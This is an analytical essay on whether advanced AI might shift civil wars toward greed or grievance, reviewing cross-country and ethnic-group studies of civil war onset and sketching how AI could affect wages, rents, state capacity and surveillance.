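# Would Advanced AI Shift Civil Conflict Toward Greed or Grievance?

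## What do greed and grievance mean, and what would count as a shift between them?

A civil war is a war within one state between its government and at least one organised armed group. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted roughly 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and conservatively estimated that they killed 16.2 million people, about five times as many as interstate wars killed in the same period.

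People have long disagreed about why civil wars start. The grievance explanation is that people rebel to redress or avenge something they see as an injustice. The greed explanation is that they rebel because fighting brings pay, loot or control of revenue. A third explanation is opportunity, the conditions that make rebellion possible or easy whatever the rebels want. Advanced AI is relevant to this dispute because it could change what there is to seize, what ordinary work pays, and how well a government can police its territory.

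### Counting civil wars

Researchers distinguish civil war from riots and small clashes mainly by the number of deaths. The usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year comes from J. David Singer and Melvin Small of the Correlates of War project, which built the first large dataset of wars. Collier and Hoeffler (2004) adopted it in *Greed and grievance in civil war* and added that each side must suffer at least 5% of the deaths, to exclude one-sided massacres. Fearon and Laitin instead required 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, with an average of at least 100 a year.

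The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which publishes the most widely used current figures, sets a much lower threshold. It records a state-based armed conflict when a government and an organised opponent fight over government or territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It reserves the word "war" for 1,000 or more. *Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2010) reports that a third of all nations had experienced civil war in the preceding half-century by the higher threshold, and more than half by the lower one. Any threshold also produces odd borderline cases. Thirty deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but thirty spread from November to February may not, because each calendar year could have fewer than 25 (Pettersson, 2026, *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*).

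UCDP counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in a series that begins in 1946, and 13 of them were wars, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026). Eight of the 65 were between states. The other 57 were within states, as NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* reported. But the interstate war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for about 62% of the year's battle deaths.

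*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the published 2024 figure of 61 conflicts. Subtracting that from 65 would probably understate the increase. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) describes 65 as six more than in any earlier year, which suggests that UCDP has since revised the 2024 count downward. Rustad also finds that the 65 conflicts were concentrated in 35 countries, only 16 of which had a single conflict. Myanmar had five civil conflicts at once.

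None of these totals shows how often civil wars begin. Researchers call a beginning an onset, and they have to decide what counts as one. Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz (2024), in *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook*, count both new conflicts and old ones that restart, and let users choose whether a restart must follow more than one, two, three, five, ten or twenty quiet years. One version of their data leaves out onsets that occur while the country already has a civil conflict, and another includes them.

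The prevalence of civil war can rise even when onsets do not. Fearon and Laitin found that about 2.31 civil wars started each year after 1945, with no trend, but only about 1.85 ended, so the number in progress climbed for decades. A technology that only made civil wars harder to end would likewise raise UCDP's annual total without causing any new wars.

### Motive and opportunity

Collier and Hoeffler, two Oxford economists, compare the problem to a murder inquiry: rebellion needs both a motive and an opportunity. The two kinds of explanation differ in what they treat as rare. If severe grievances are rare, then finding them should tell us where wars will start. If discontent and the wish for gain are common everywhere, neither can explain why one country has a war and its neighbour does not, and the explanation has to lie in the unusual circumstances that let a rebel army form and survive.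 (Collier and Hoeffler's statistics favoured opportunity, though what they measured is open to dispute.)

The word "greed" has caused unnecessary confusion. In *Greed and grievance in civil wars*, an earlier version of the study, Collier and Hoeffler (2002) described their "greed" theory as one about the ability to finance a rebellion. Two years later they called much the same thing "opportunity". The second label is better, because being able to pay for an army is not a motive. A movement with purely religious aims also has to buy rifles. Greed in the strict sense is the desire for material gain from fighting, and it can be widespread in a country that has no rebellion.

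*Beyond greed and grievance* (Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner, 2009) extends the argument to the feasibility hypothesis, which holds that a rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily possible. On this view, the rebels' aims are almost accidental, because they depend on which leader takes the opportunity first, and that leader may want a new constitution or control of a diamond mine.

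These ideas are hard to test against each other, as the evidence on low income shows. In Collier and Hoeffler's data, income averaged $1,645 a head at the start of five-year periods in which a civil war broke out, and $4,219 at the start of periods without one. They interpret low income as opportunity, because rebels can recruit cheaply where people give up little in civilian earnings by joining. Economists call those lost earnings the opportunity cost of joining. But Collier and Hoeffler concede that poverty may equally be a grievance. Fearon and Laitin instead interpret low income as a sign that the state is too poor to run a competent administration, police and army, which also gives rebels an opportunity, but one unrelated to wages. Blattman and Miguel call the link between low income and civil war one of the most robust in the field, but point out that part of it exists because war makes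 countries poor.

So researchers can use the same number to support opposite theories, and they have. *Why do civil wars occur?* (2011), a critique of the whole division, notes that most scholars treat economic development as a matter of opportunity and regime type as a matter of grievance. The political scientist Barbara Walter placed income under grievance, while Gregory Saxton and Michelle Benson placed it under motivation and moved regime type to opportunity. A writer who says that "economic factors" explain civil war may therefore mean any of these things.

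### A condition for joining

A little arithmetic keeps the ideas apart. Suppose a person joins a rebel group if

L + G > w + r

Greed is L, the material gain the person expects from fighting, and grievance is G, the value the person places on redress. The terms on the other side belong to opportunity. They are w, the earnings the person gives up by joining, and r, the expected harm from injury or punishment beyond the danger of staying at home.

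Suppose that for one person L = 90, G = 30, w = 100 and r = 40. This person would gain 120 by joining and lose 140, so they stay home. If the local economy fails and w falls to 60, the loss drops to 100 and they join. They are no greedier or more aggrieved than before, but their alternative to joining has got worse.

G should include only what a person gets from joining the rebellion. If a rebellion wins fairer treatment for a whole region, people who never fought benefit too, so a calculating person might let others take the risk. Collier and colleagues use this point to doubt that the pursuit of justice can account for many rebellions. It has less force if people value taking part for its own sake or want to take revenge themselves. How large G is in practice is an empirical question.

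Willing recruits also need a rebel group with enough money to support the smallest force that can survive against the government. The stronger the government, the larger that force has to be. Roughly, the group's revenue has to cover the cost per fighter times this minimum number, and at least that many people have to satisfy the joining condition. Collier and colleagues cite an estimate that the Tamil Tigers, a fairly small separatist group in Sri Lanka, spent $200 million to $350 million a year, or 20% to 34% of the economic output of the area they controlled. By comparison, Britain's Conservative Party, then in opposition and unusually well funded, spent about $50 million, or 0.002% of British output. Most groups with a complaint against their government could never raise money on the Tigers' scale, however strong the complaint.

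A rebellion needs a minimum of money and fighters. Fearon and Laitin argue that under the right conditions a few hardened guerrillas can sustain an insurgency. If so, the average level of grievance in a country is a poor guide to its risk of civil conflict, because a small and very angry minority may be enough.

The same revenue can also help a group meet both requirements. A group that controls a diamond field can pay its fighters, which raises L, and buy weapons, which helps it clear the financial hurdle. A correlation between diamonds and war therefore cannot show by itself whether the diamonds gave the group a motive to fight or the means to do it.

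### More conflict, or different motives?

In the example, the fall in the wage w turned someone into a rebel without changing their motives. Motives can also change without affecting the decision to rebel. Suppose the same person's L drops from 90 to 30 while G rises from 30 to 90. They now care mostly about redress instead of money, but the sum is still 120, so they still stay home at the old wage and join at the lower one. Evidence on whether AI would cause more civil conflict therefore does not settle whether it would change what the fighting is about, or vice versa.

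However, the mix of motives in a rebel army can change even when no individual's motives do. Suppose there is a second person with L = 20 and G = 130, for whom joining is worth 150. At the original wage of 100, the second person fights while the first stays home, and grievance makes up 87% of the rebel force's total motivation. When w falls to 60 for both, the first person joins too, mainly for the money, and grievance drops to 59% of the total. With other numbers, the newcomers could be the more aggrieved.

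A shift toward greed means that material gain makes up a larger part of what motivates the people who fight, either because L has risen relative to G or because different people are now fighting. Work by the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, which Collier and colleagues discuss, gives some support to the second route. He argued that where there is loot, the recruits who come for it gradually turn a rebel organisation into a looting one, whatever its founders intended.

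Such a shift is difficult to detect in data. Collier and Hoeffler say that they cannot observe motives. Rebel leaders have good reason to talk about injustice, since it makes better propaganda than pay. UCDP records whether the parties claim to be fighting over government or territory, but Pettersson warns that this "says nothing about why the parties are fighting."

Researchers can look for events that change one term and leave the others roughly alone. Collier and Hoeffler give an example from the Russian civil war, in which the Red and White armies together had four million desertions. The desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter. Most recruits were peasants, and at harvest time their labour was worth far more at home. Their political opinions are unlikely to have changed with the seasons. The comparison is imperfect, because summer may also have made it easier to desert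 and live off the land, and it concerns leaving an army rather than starting a war. Still, it is much better evidence about w than a comparison of rich and poor countries, which differ in every term at once.

### Where AI could enter

AI could affect the joining condition and the rebels' budget through at least four channels. The first is rent, the income from controlling a scarce asset minus the cost of producing it.

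| Channel | Most direct effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from AI | L and rebel revenue rise if an armed group can seize the asset or tax it | G rises if one group keeps the gains and shuts others out |
| Demand for labour | w falls if employers need fewer people, and rises if AI makes workers more valuable | G rises if people see the loss of work as an injustice |
| State capacity | r and the smallest viable rebel army grow if governments gain more from AI than rebels do | Both shrink if rebels gain more |
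| Surveillance | r rises for people whom the state can identify as rebels | G rises if the state uses it to punish a whole group |

Every entry is an inference from the condition above. No study has measured AI's effect on the onset of civil war.

The side effects can undo the main ones. Fearon and Laitin describe how weak states often answer guerrillas with brutal and indiscriminate retaliation, which drives uninvolved villagers into the rebel ranks. The villagers' G goes up, and their r, the extra danger of joining, may go down because staying home is no longer safe. A surveillance system that lets a government pick out actual rebels would raise r instead, so the effect depends heavily on how the government uses it.

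The size of each effect depends on the kind of AI. Present AI can do some paid tasks and help with others. The relevant wage is the one open to a likely recruit, who in past wars was usually a young man in a poor country and often a farm worker, so AI that automates office work elsewhere affects that wage only indirectly. Labour-replacing AI, able to do most paid work more cheaply than people, could lower w for most of a population at once, and a much larger share of income would then go to whoever owned or controlled the machines. It might also make the joining condition less important, because if machines could do most of the fighting, both rebel leaders and governments would need money and equipment more than willing recruits. Evidence from wars fought by people would then be a weaker guide, though it is hard to say how much weaker.

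Researchers studying AI and war have so far given little attention to any of this. Kempkey and colleagues find that existing work deals almost exclusively with conflict between great powers, on the reasoning that a clash between nuclear-armed states would do the most harm. Their own paper tries to widen the field to civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power confrontation. But they treat these conflicts as causes, asking whether, as AI advances, they increase the chance of great-power war, the harm from catastrophic terrorism and the harm from losing control of AI systems. They judge the first two links likely and the third too speculative to settle, and they stress that they are judging the direction of an effect, not its size. The best available evidence on how AI might affect the start of civil wars is indirect. It comes from studies of wages, resource prices,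 repression and political exclusion, most of them covering wars that began before modern AI existed.

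## Why did the first cross-country studies favour opportunity over grievance?

The first large statistical studies compared countries where civil wars started with countries where none did. Poverty, slow growth and a recent war separated the two groups fairly well, while national measures of inequality, repression and ethnic division mostly did not, at least among countries with similar incomes. Many readers took these findings about where wars start as findings about what rebels want.

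Collier and Hoeffler began this work with a 1998 paper that covered 98 countries and used only four explanatory variables. They assumed that rebels lose money while they fight and hope to profit afterwards. In 2004 they called that assumption untenable, because rebel groups often more than cover their costs during a war. The 1998 paper had also combined the questions of why wars start and why they last. The 2004 study separated them and dealt only with why wars start.

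### What Collier and Hoeffler compared

The study covered 161 countries and 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. Collier and Hoeffler divided the forty years into five-year periods and tested whether conditions at the start of a period, or in the five years before it, predicted a war during it. They left out periods in which an old war simply continued.

Nobody can measure opportunity or grievance directly, so they chose measurable stand-ins, or proxies. The table compares the 78 periods in which a war broke out with the 1,089 in which none did. (Pakistan had two wars in one period.) A Gini coefficient runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (complete inequality).

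| Proxy | What it stood for | War broke out | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | Earnings a recruit gives up | $1,645 | $4,219 |
| Male secondary school enrolment | Earnings a recruit gives up | 30% | 44% |
| Yearly growth, previous five years | Earnings a recruit gives up | −0.2% | 1.7% |
| Primary commodity exports, share of output | Rebel finance | 15% | 17% |
| Emigrants in the US, share of home population | Rebel finance | 0.4% | 1.8% |
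| Months since the last civil war | Cost of weapons and skills | 221 | 334 |
| Mountainous land | Safe havens | 25% | 15% |
| Democracy score, 0 to 10 | Repression | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Ethnic diversity index, 0 to 100 | Ethnic hatred | 53 | 39 |
| Largest ethnic group is 45–90% of people | Political exclusion | 45% of cases | 47% of cases |
| Income inequality (Gini) | Economic injustice | 0.410 | 0.406 |
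| Land inequality (Gini) | Economic injustice | 0.631 | 0.641 |

These averages are less one-sided than the study's reputation suggests. Inequality was almost identical in the two groups, which counts against one kind of grievance explanation. But countries that later went to war were much less democratic and more ethnically diverse. Both sources of rebel finance were also smaller before wars, the opposite of what the opportunity explanation predicts.

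Collier and Hoeffler used logit regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. They first tested opportunity and grievance in separate models. The opportunity measures fitted the data better, with a pseudo R-squared (a rough measure of fit, where 0 means the variables add nothing) of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the grievance measures. Democracy clearly reduced the risk of war in the grievance model, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they put all the measures into one model. Adding the grievance measures to the opportunity model improved the fit no more than chance could explain (p = 0.165), while adding the opportunity measures to the grievance model improved it significantly (p < 0.001). Their final model included only one grievance proxy, ethnic dominance, defined as the largest group making up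 45% to 90% of the population. Ethnic dominance nearly doubled the risk.

This contest is weaker evidence against grievance than it looks. The combined model estimated fifteen coefficients from only 46 wars, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of repression or diversity. Controlling for income may also hide part of grievance's effect. If a government that excludes much of its population also keeps the country poor, the regression will attribute the resulting wars to poverty. Fearon and Laitin also found that ethnic diversity stopped predicting war once they controlled for income, but they accept that it could still cause war indirectly by making countries poor or states weak.

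In the final model, a country with average characteristics had an 11.5% risk of a new civil war over five years. Raising male secondary enrolment by ten percentage points cut this to 8.6%, and raising economic growth by one percentage point cut it to 10.4%. Right after a civil war the risk was about 32%, and it fell by roughly one percentage point for each year of peace.

### The commodity result

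The most famous finding was that dependence on exports of primary commodities, which are raw materials and farm products such as oil, timber and coffee, raised the risk of civil war. Collier and Hoeffler reasoned that rebels can finance themselves by extorting money from the people who produce these goods. The regression produced this result even though average dependence on these exports was slightly lower before wars.

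The answer lies in the spread. The standard deviation of the export share was 0.11 before wars and 0.19 otherwise. Peaceful countries tended to export either very few commodities or a great many, and the countries that went to war were mostly in between. Two groups like that can have the same average even if the risk changes a lot along the scale. Collier and Hoeffler therefore included both the export share and its square. If x is exports as a share of output, commodities add this much to the logarithm of the odds of war:

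18.9x − 29.4x²

The first term matters more at low values of x, but the second outweighs it at high ones. With all other variables at their averages, these coefficients imply a five-year risk of about 1% for a country with no commodity exports, 11.5% when they make up 16% of output (the average), 22% at around a third, and 3% at 60%. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that the risk eventually falls because a government with huge revenues, such as Saudi Arabia's, can afford forces that no rebel army could challenge. The risk still rose and then fell when they left out Saudi Arabia and three other peaceful countries with very high exports.

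The link between commodity exports and civil war did not hold up as well when other people analysed the data. Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, started from the dataset behind an earlier version of the study, whose regressions had left out 27 of the 79 wars because of missing data. Using single years instead of five-year periods brought 16 of those wars back into the sample, and commodity exports no longer helped to predict war. Estimating the missing figures statistically, so as to include every war, also weakened the result. Fearon also found almost no sign that risk rises and then falls as exports grow. Risk seemed to keep rising at a slowing rate, and in the yearly data even that pattern could have been chance.

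Fearon also thought the proxy was bad. The export figures leave out gems and illegal drugs, the goods most people associate with rebel finance. They mainly capture oil and cash crops, which are hard to sell in quantity without control of a national distribution system. Still, Fearon thought that better funding for rebels probably does raise the risk of war. Oil exports predicted war somewhat better than other commodities did. Fearon's explanation is that oil money makes the state a more tempting prize and lets rulers get by without a competent administration. The more tempting prize would create a rapacity effect, in which people fight more because there is more to seize, and this involves greed in the strict sense. The weak administration is a matter of opportunity.

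In 2009 Collier and colleagues replied with newer data. They found that the hump fitted better than Fearon's flattening curve, and that it remained when they added fuel exports. But the effect was much smaller, with the risk now peaking at 5.0% when exports were about a quarter of output, compared with 2.2% for a country with none. It was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and not even at that level when they used a different list of wars or counted only each country's first war. It also weakened when they filled in missing figures to include all 84 wars in their new list. They blame this last result on official statistics, which miss large illegal exports of drugs, gems and timber from countries such as Afghanistan and Cambodia. That is plausible, but in saying so they largely concede Fearon's point that official exports are a poor guide to what rebels can sell.

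*The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics* (Nathan 2005) lists other attempts to reproduce the result. Ibrahim Elbadawi and Nicholas Sambanis did not find it. Håvard Hegre found it when he counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths a year, but not when he lowered the threshold to 25. This might mean that resources make conflicts deadlier without making them more common. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed 14 studies and concluded that oil does raise the risk of conflict, especially separatist conflict. Gems and drugs tended to lengthen wars but not to start them, and legal farm products had no evident link with war. Ross also examined seven gem-producing countries that had civil wars in the 1990s. In most of them, the gem trade became important only long after the fighting had begun.

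The part of the 2004 study that came closest to evidence of greed was also the least reliable. Later studies of price changes are a better test because they follow the same places over time.

### Why do poor countries have more civil wars?

The link between low income and war has held up better, but the reason for it is still disputed. Collier and Hoeffler argue that rebels are cheap to recruit where incomes are low, while Fearon and Laitin argue that poor countries tend to have weak states.

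Fearon and Laitin studied individual years instead of five-year periods and covered a longer span, 1945 to 1999. Each $1,000 less in income per head was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Over a decade, the risk was 18% for a country at the tenth percentile of income ($573 a head), 11% at the median ($1,995) and 1% at the ninetieth percentile ($9,505). They attribute most of this pattern to policing. Guerrillas start out weak, and even a mediocre army could destroy them if it knew who and where they were. Rich states have roads, local officials and informants in the countryside, which many poor states lack.

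Their other results fit this account. The odds of war were about five times higher in a country's first two years of independence, when it had just lost the backing of an imperial army. Recent political instability raised the odds by about 67%. A country that was half mountainous had a 13.2% risk of war over a decade, compared with 6.5% for a similar country with no mountains. None of these factors has much to do with wages. Discrimination against minority languages or religions did not predict war, and neither did income inequality, democracy or civil liberties once the researchers controlled for income.

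The case against the wage explanation is weaker. Fearon and Laitin point out that schooling and the share of young men predict war less well than income does, which would be odd if income mattered mainly through the supply of recruits. But they call this evidence consistent with their view rather than definitive, and they also accept that poverty helps rebels recruit.

War causes poverty, so a link between low income and war may not show that poverty causes war. Collier and Hoeffler checked this by leaving out repeat wars, and income still mattered. Nathan objects that violence often continues at a low level for years before it reaches 1,000 deaths, so it can depress an economy before the official start of even a first war. Collier and colleagues later used a stronger method, predicting each country's income from its distance from Washington, its access to a seaport and how much of it lies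 in the tropics, none of which war can change. The estimated effect of income more than doubled. This is decent evidence that the link doesn't run only from war to poverty. It is much weaker evidence about the mechanism, because geography could also affect war in other ways, for example by making a territory hard to govern. In the same paper, income stopped being significant when they switched to UCDP's list of wars.

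AI's effect on the risk of rebellion depends a lot on whether wages or state strength drives that risk. If wages do, AI that lowers the earnings of likely recruits should make rebellion more likely. If state strength does, a government that kept its revenue and its police while wages collapsed might face little extra danger. In the countries these researchers studied, wages and state strength tended to rise together. Labour-replacing AI could push them in opposite directions, and we cannot learn what would happen then by comparing rich and poor countries.

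### From greed to feasibility

By 2009, Collier and colleagues had largely given up on explaining civil war by motive. Their feasibility hypothesis makes the testable prediction that anything making rebellion easier should raise the risk of war, even if it gives nobody a new reason to fight. Income, growth and commodity exports could each affect both motive and feasibility, so the researchers highlighted three new variables that seemed less ambiguous.

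The most persuasive evidence comes from French military protection. From 1965 to 1999, France kept bases in its former African colonies and in effect guaranteed the security of their governments. Collier and colleagues estimate that these countries had a 2.6% risk of civil war over five years, compared with the 8.2% expected from their other characteristics. They conclude that people do not start rebellions they expect a foreign army to crush. Being a former French colony made no clear difference by itself, which counts against an explanation based on French culture or administration. Fearon and Laitin had noticed the same pattern. Before 1990, three civil wars began in the 16 former French colonies south of the Sahara, compared with 17 in the region's other 25 states. The numbers are small, but it is hard to think of a grievance that would explain the difference.

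The share of men aged 15 to 29 in the population represents the supply of recruits. Doubling it raised the estimated risk from 4.6% to 19.7%. Mountains represent safe havens. Nepal's estimated risk was 7%, and would have been 3.5% if the country were flat. Collier and colleagues admit that both measures could also reflect grievance, since older people may exploit the young, and mountain regions may be unusually poor.

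In their main model, only French protection is significant at the usual 5% level, though they describe all three variables as significant. The p-values are 0.12 for young men and 0.14 for mountains. The result for young men is stronger in several checks, including the one that covers all 84 wars.

Collier and colleagues use these uncertain estimates to compare two hypothetical, otherwise average countries. One has French protection, half the usual share of young men and no mountains. The other has no protection, twice the usual share of young men and Nepal's terrain. Their predicted five-year risks are 0.6% and 32.9%. But the paper's coefficients imply that more than half of this gap (measured in log-odds) comes from the difference in the share of young men, whose effect is not reliably distinguishable from zero in the main model.

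A second comparison has a simpler problem, which seems to be an arithmetic slip. It compares one hard-to-attack country of 50 million people with five easy-to-attack countries of 10 million each, and reports a 99.8% chance of at least one war among the five. But the paper puts the risk in each small country at 28.5%, so the chance that all five avoid war is 0.715⁵, or about 19%, and the chance of at least one war is about 81%. Using 0.285 in place of 0.715 gives the published figure.

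Even 81% is high. But the comparison cannot show that feasibility matters more than motive, because it moves the feasibility variables from one end of their range to the other while keeping everything related to motive at its average. Nobody ran the reverse comparison, varying motive while keeping feasibility at its average. The paper does establish, mostly through the French case, that deterrence can prevent civil wars among people who may have had plenty of reasons to fight.

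### What happened to grievance?

Collier and Hoeffler call greed and misperceived grievance "observationally equivalent" in their data, because if every society contains groups with an exaggerated sense of injustice, the same conditions will predict rebellions by those groups and rebellions for profit. Fearon records that the *Financial Times* ran the headline "Rebels Fight for Loot Not Causes" when the first version of their research appeared in 2000, but their published paper does not support so strong a claim.

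Collier and Hoeffler's test therefore compared objective grievances, such as unusual inequality or repression, with greed and misperceived grievance combined. At most it could show that objective grievances do little to explain where wars begin, not that rebels are greedy. They say themselves that their evidence does not imply that rebels are criminals.

The argument against objective grievances depends on the proxies used to measure them, and Nathan criticises each one. The measure of ethnic dominance counts people and does not show which group holds power. Repression can either provoke or deter rebellion, because it raises both G, the value of redress, and r, the expected punishment, in the joining condition. Under white-minority rule in South Africa, years of force against peaceful protesters helped persuade the African National Congress to take up arms in 1961. Elsewhere, harsh repression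 has crushed rebel groups before they could grow. If the two effects roughly cancel out across countries, a regression will show no effect, even though repression matters a great deal.

The dispute over emigrants shows how hard it is to separate motive from opportunity. Collier and Hoeffler found that, five years after a war, the risk of renewed fighting was six times as high in a country with the largest emigrant community in their sample as in one with the smallest, though only 29 wars had the necessary data. They interpret this as opportunity, because emigrants send money to rebels. But they also say that emigrants send the money because they have preserved their hatreds, which, as Nathan replies, makes grievance part of the cause.

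The findings on ethnic diversity are another reason for caution. In 2004 Collier and Hoeffler found that a mixture of ethnic and religious groups made war less likely, provided that no group was dominant. They took this as evidence for opportunity over grievance, arguing that diverse rebel armies are harder to hold together. With the newer data, diversity made war more likely, which might support grievance instead. Doubling their diversity index from 18% to 36% raised the risk of war from 4.6% to 6.7%, and ethnic dominance no longer had a clear effect.

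Missing and inaccurate data make these problems worse. Poor countries at war often stop collecting statistics, so the wars missing from a study are not a random sample. Nathan cites an estimate that at least two-thirds of the countries in the main source of income data have margins of error of 20% to 40%, and reports that Sambanis doubts the accuracy and consistency of the death counts used to define a civil war. The best reply comes from Collier and colleagues, who estimated the missing figures for all 84 wars and found that income, growth and recent war still predicted onset. Their result does not show that the grievance proxies were sound, because filling in missing figures does not correct a proxy that measures the wrong thing.

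Nathan says that grievance can cause wars without predicting them, because rebellion is so dangerous and difficult that most aggrieved people never attempt it. This is nearly Collier and Hoeffler's opportunity explanation. Nathan disagrees with them mainly over whether grievances are about equally common everywhere. Collier and Hoeffler assume something like this without testing it, and they need it to be true if opportunity is to explain most of the variation. Nathan thinks it absurd to suppose that people in Finland feel as wronged as people in Sudan.

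National averages cannot settle whether inequality leads to rebellion, because rebellions are usually local. Nathan cites a study of 252 armed conflicts in which as many as 40% covered less than a tenth of the country's territory. Two countries with the same Gini coefficient would look equally unequal in Collier and Hoeffler's data, even if one had rich and poor people in every region and the other had nearly all its poor in a single province, where they belonged to one ethnic group. To find out whether the people in that province are more likely to rebel, researchers have to measure the position of groups instead of countries.

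## Does shutting groups out of power start civil wars?

Ethnic groups with no share of central government are about three times as likely to rebel as groups that have one, after researchers adjust for income, group size and earlier conflict. This is fairly good evidence that grievance matters, but wars also push groups out of government, which explains part of the pattern.

### Measuring groups instead of countries

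The usual index of ethnic diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups, so it doesn't measure whether any group is shut out of power. If one group makes up 80% of a population and another 20%, the index is 32% whether the groups share the cabinet or one bars the other from every public office. Similarly, the Gini coefficient measures overall income inequality, not inequality between groups. In Russia, incomes look fairly equal by that measure, yet some ethnic minorities are much poorer than the national average.

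Researchers call inequality between groups horizontal inequality. Frances Stewart, who developed the idea, includes differences in political power, wealth, social position and cultural status. In *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, Østby (2008) used household surveys from 36 developing countries and found that social inequality between groups predicted new conflicts from 1986 to 2004, while inequality between individuals did not.

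Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, used a new dataset, Ethnic Power Relations, to identify who runs the government, which household surveys do not show. The dataset covers 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. Nearly a hundred specialists helped judge which ethnic groups mattered in national politics and how much executive power their representatives held. A group counts as relevant if at least one organisation claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state discriminates against it politically. Executive power means the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army.

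Some groups rule alone or with a few token outsiders, and others share power as senior or junior partners. The rest count as politically excluded, including groups that run a region or have declared one independent. Other excluded groups are powerless or face deliberate discrimination that keeps them out of both national and regional office.

The table shows how often ethnic conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year began in the name of each kind of group. A group-year is one group observed for one year.

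| Group's position | Group-years | New conflicts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Excluded, with regional autonomy | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Excluded and powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Excluded by active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Excluded, with self-declared independence | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

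Cederman and colleagues report that excluded groups rebelled at an overall rate of 0.66% and included groups at 0.23%. But the 0.23% figure includes groups that ruled alone or nearly alone, which by definition could not rebel against the state. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33%, half the rate for excluded groups. The threefold difference comes from a regression that also leaves out those ruling groups and adjusts for the other characteristics.

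Groups with regional autonomy rebelled no more often than groups that shared power in the national government. Some local power may be enough to keep the peace, although governments may also grant autonomy mainly to groups they don't expect to fight.

Losing power seems to raise the risk of civil war even more than lacking it does. A group whose position had worsened in the previous two years had about five times the risk of conflict. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to anger at the loss. Opportunity could also contribute, since ousted ministers and officers may keep their contacts, followers and weapons.

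These results answer part of Collier and Hoeffler's argument that grievances are too common to explain war. A group's access to power makes a large difference to its chance of starting a conflict, and it should make none if grievance were equally strong everywhere. However, exclusion is common, at 61% of all group-years, and at the rate in the table even a group facing active discrimination would have only about a 9% chance of starting a conflict over a decade.

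### Poorer groups, richer groups

Excluded groups are often poor as well, so poverty might explain their rebellions. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, laid a map of ethnic settlement over a grid of local economic output in 1990 to estimate each group's output per head. If g is that figure and G is the national average, their main measure of inequality is

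[ln(g/G)]²

This measure is zero for a group at the national average and grows as the group gets richer or poorer than that. The main analysis left out groups with fewer than 500,000 people, because their estimates were unreliable, and covered 42 new conflicts between 1991 and 2005.

Their coefficient of 1.73 implies that the odds of conflict are 2.3 times as high for a group with half or twice the average output as for a similar group with average output. For a group with a third or three times the average, the odds are about eight times as high. Political exclusion multiplied the odds by 3.2 even after accounting for economic inequality.

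Squaring the measure forces the effect to be the same for rich and poor groups. When the researchers estimated the effects separately, both still fought more, though the evidence was stronger for poor groups. In Yugoslavia, the Albanians of Kosovo were among the poorest groups, and the Slovenes and Croats were the richest. The proposed explanation is that poor groups feel neglected, while rich ones resent subsidising everyone else.

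The result for rich groups could equally be evidence of greed, because people who resent subsidising other regions would also gain financially from keeping the money. Subtracting oil from the output figures made the effect larger, which suggests that these groups were not mainly fighting over oil. They could still have wanted to keep the taxes from other industries.

The map covers only one year, and it shows almost no regional differences in Myanmar, where the real differences are large. The link with inequality held only for wars over territory.

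In *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014), Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch turned the group data into country-level measures to compare them directly with the Gini coefficient and the diversity index. They examined 183 onsets between 1960 and 2005. The risk was higher in countries that discriminated politically against a large group, or where one group was far poorer than the national average. Income inequality between individuals made no clear difference overall. Having one very rich group also made no clear difference, which casts some doubt on the 2011 result.

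Different inequalities also predicted different wars:

- Political discrimination against a large group predicted ethnic wars over control of the government. Moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile of discrimination raised the yearly risk from under 0.3% to 1.3%.
- A very poor ethnic group predicted wars over territory.
- Inequality between individuals predicted only non-ethnic wars.

Studies that combine all civil wars could easily miss these relationships. When Buhaug and colleagues switched to Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars, ethnic diversity no longer had a clear overall effect, but discrimination against a large group still doubled the risk.

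Their forecasting test was less impressive. They fitted the models to data up to 1999, then predicted which of 130 countries would have a new civil war over the next decade. The model with group measures correctly predicted 8 of the 26 that did, compared with 4 for the model with the standard measures, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. (The paper gives the success rate as 44%, but 8 out of 26 is 31%.) Measuring group inequality improved the forecast, but the model still missed most of the wars.

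Bringing more groups into government does not always prevent civil war either. Fewer than a third of the country-years in this study had ethnic power-sharing, but more than 60% of the ethnic wars over government began under it. *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (Wimmer, Cederman and Min, 2009) similarly found that violent infighting was more likely where many elites shared power. Governments may share power because they already fear a war, so it is hard to know how much of this risk power-sharing causes.

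### Which came first, exclusion or war?

Rulers may consider the danger of rebellion when they choose which groups to exclude. If they give posts to the groups most able to rebel, the groups left outside will be relatively harmless, and a regression will underestimate the effect of exclusion. If they expel dangerous rivals to prevent a coup, it will overestimate the effect. The political scientist Philip Roessler found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa tend to expel rivals, because they prefer a distant rebellion to a threat from inside the regime.

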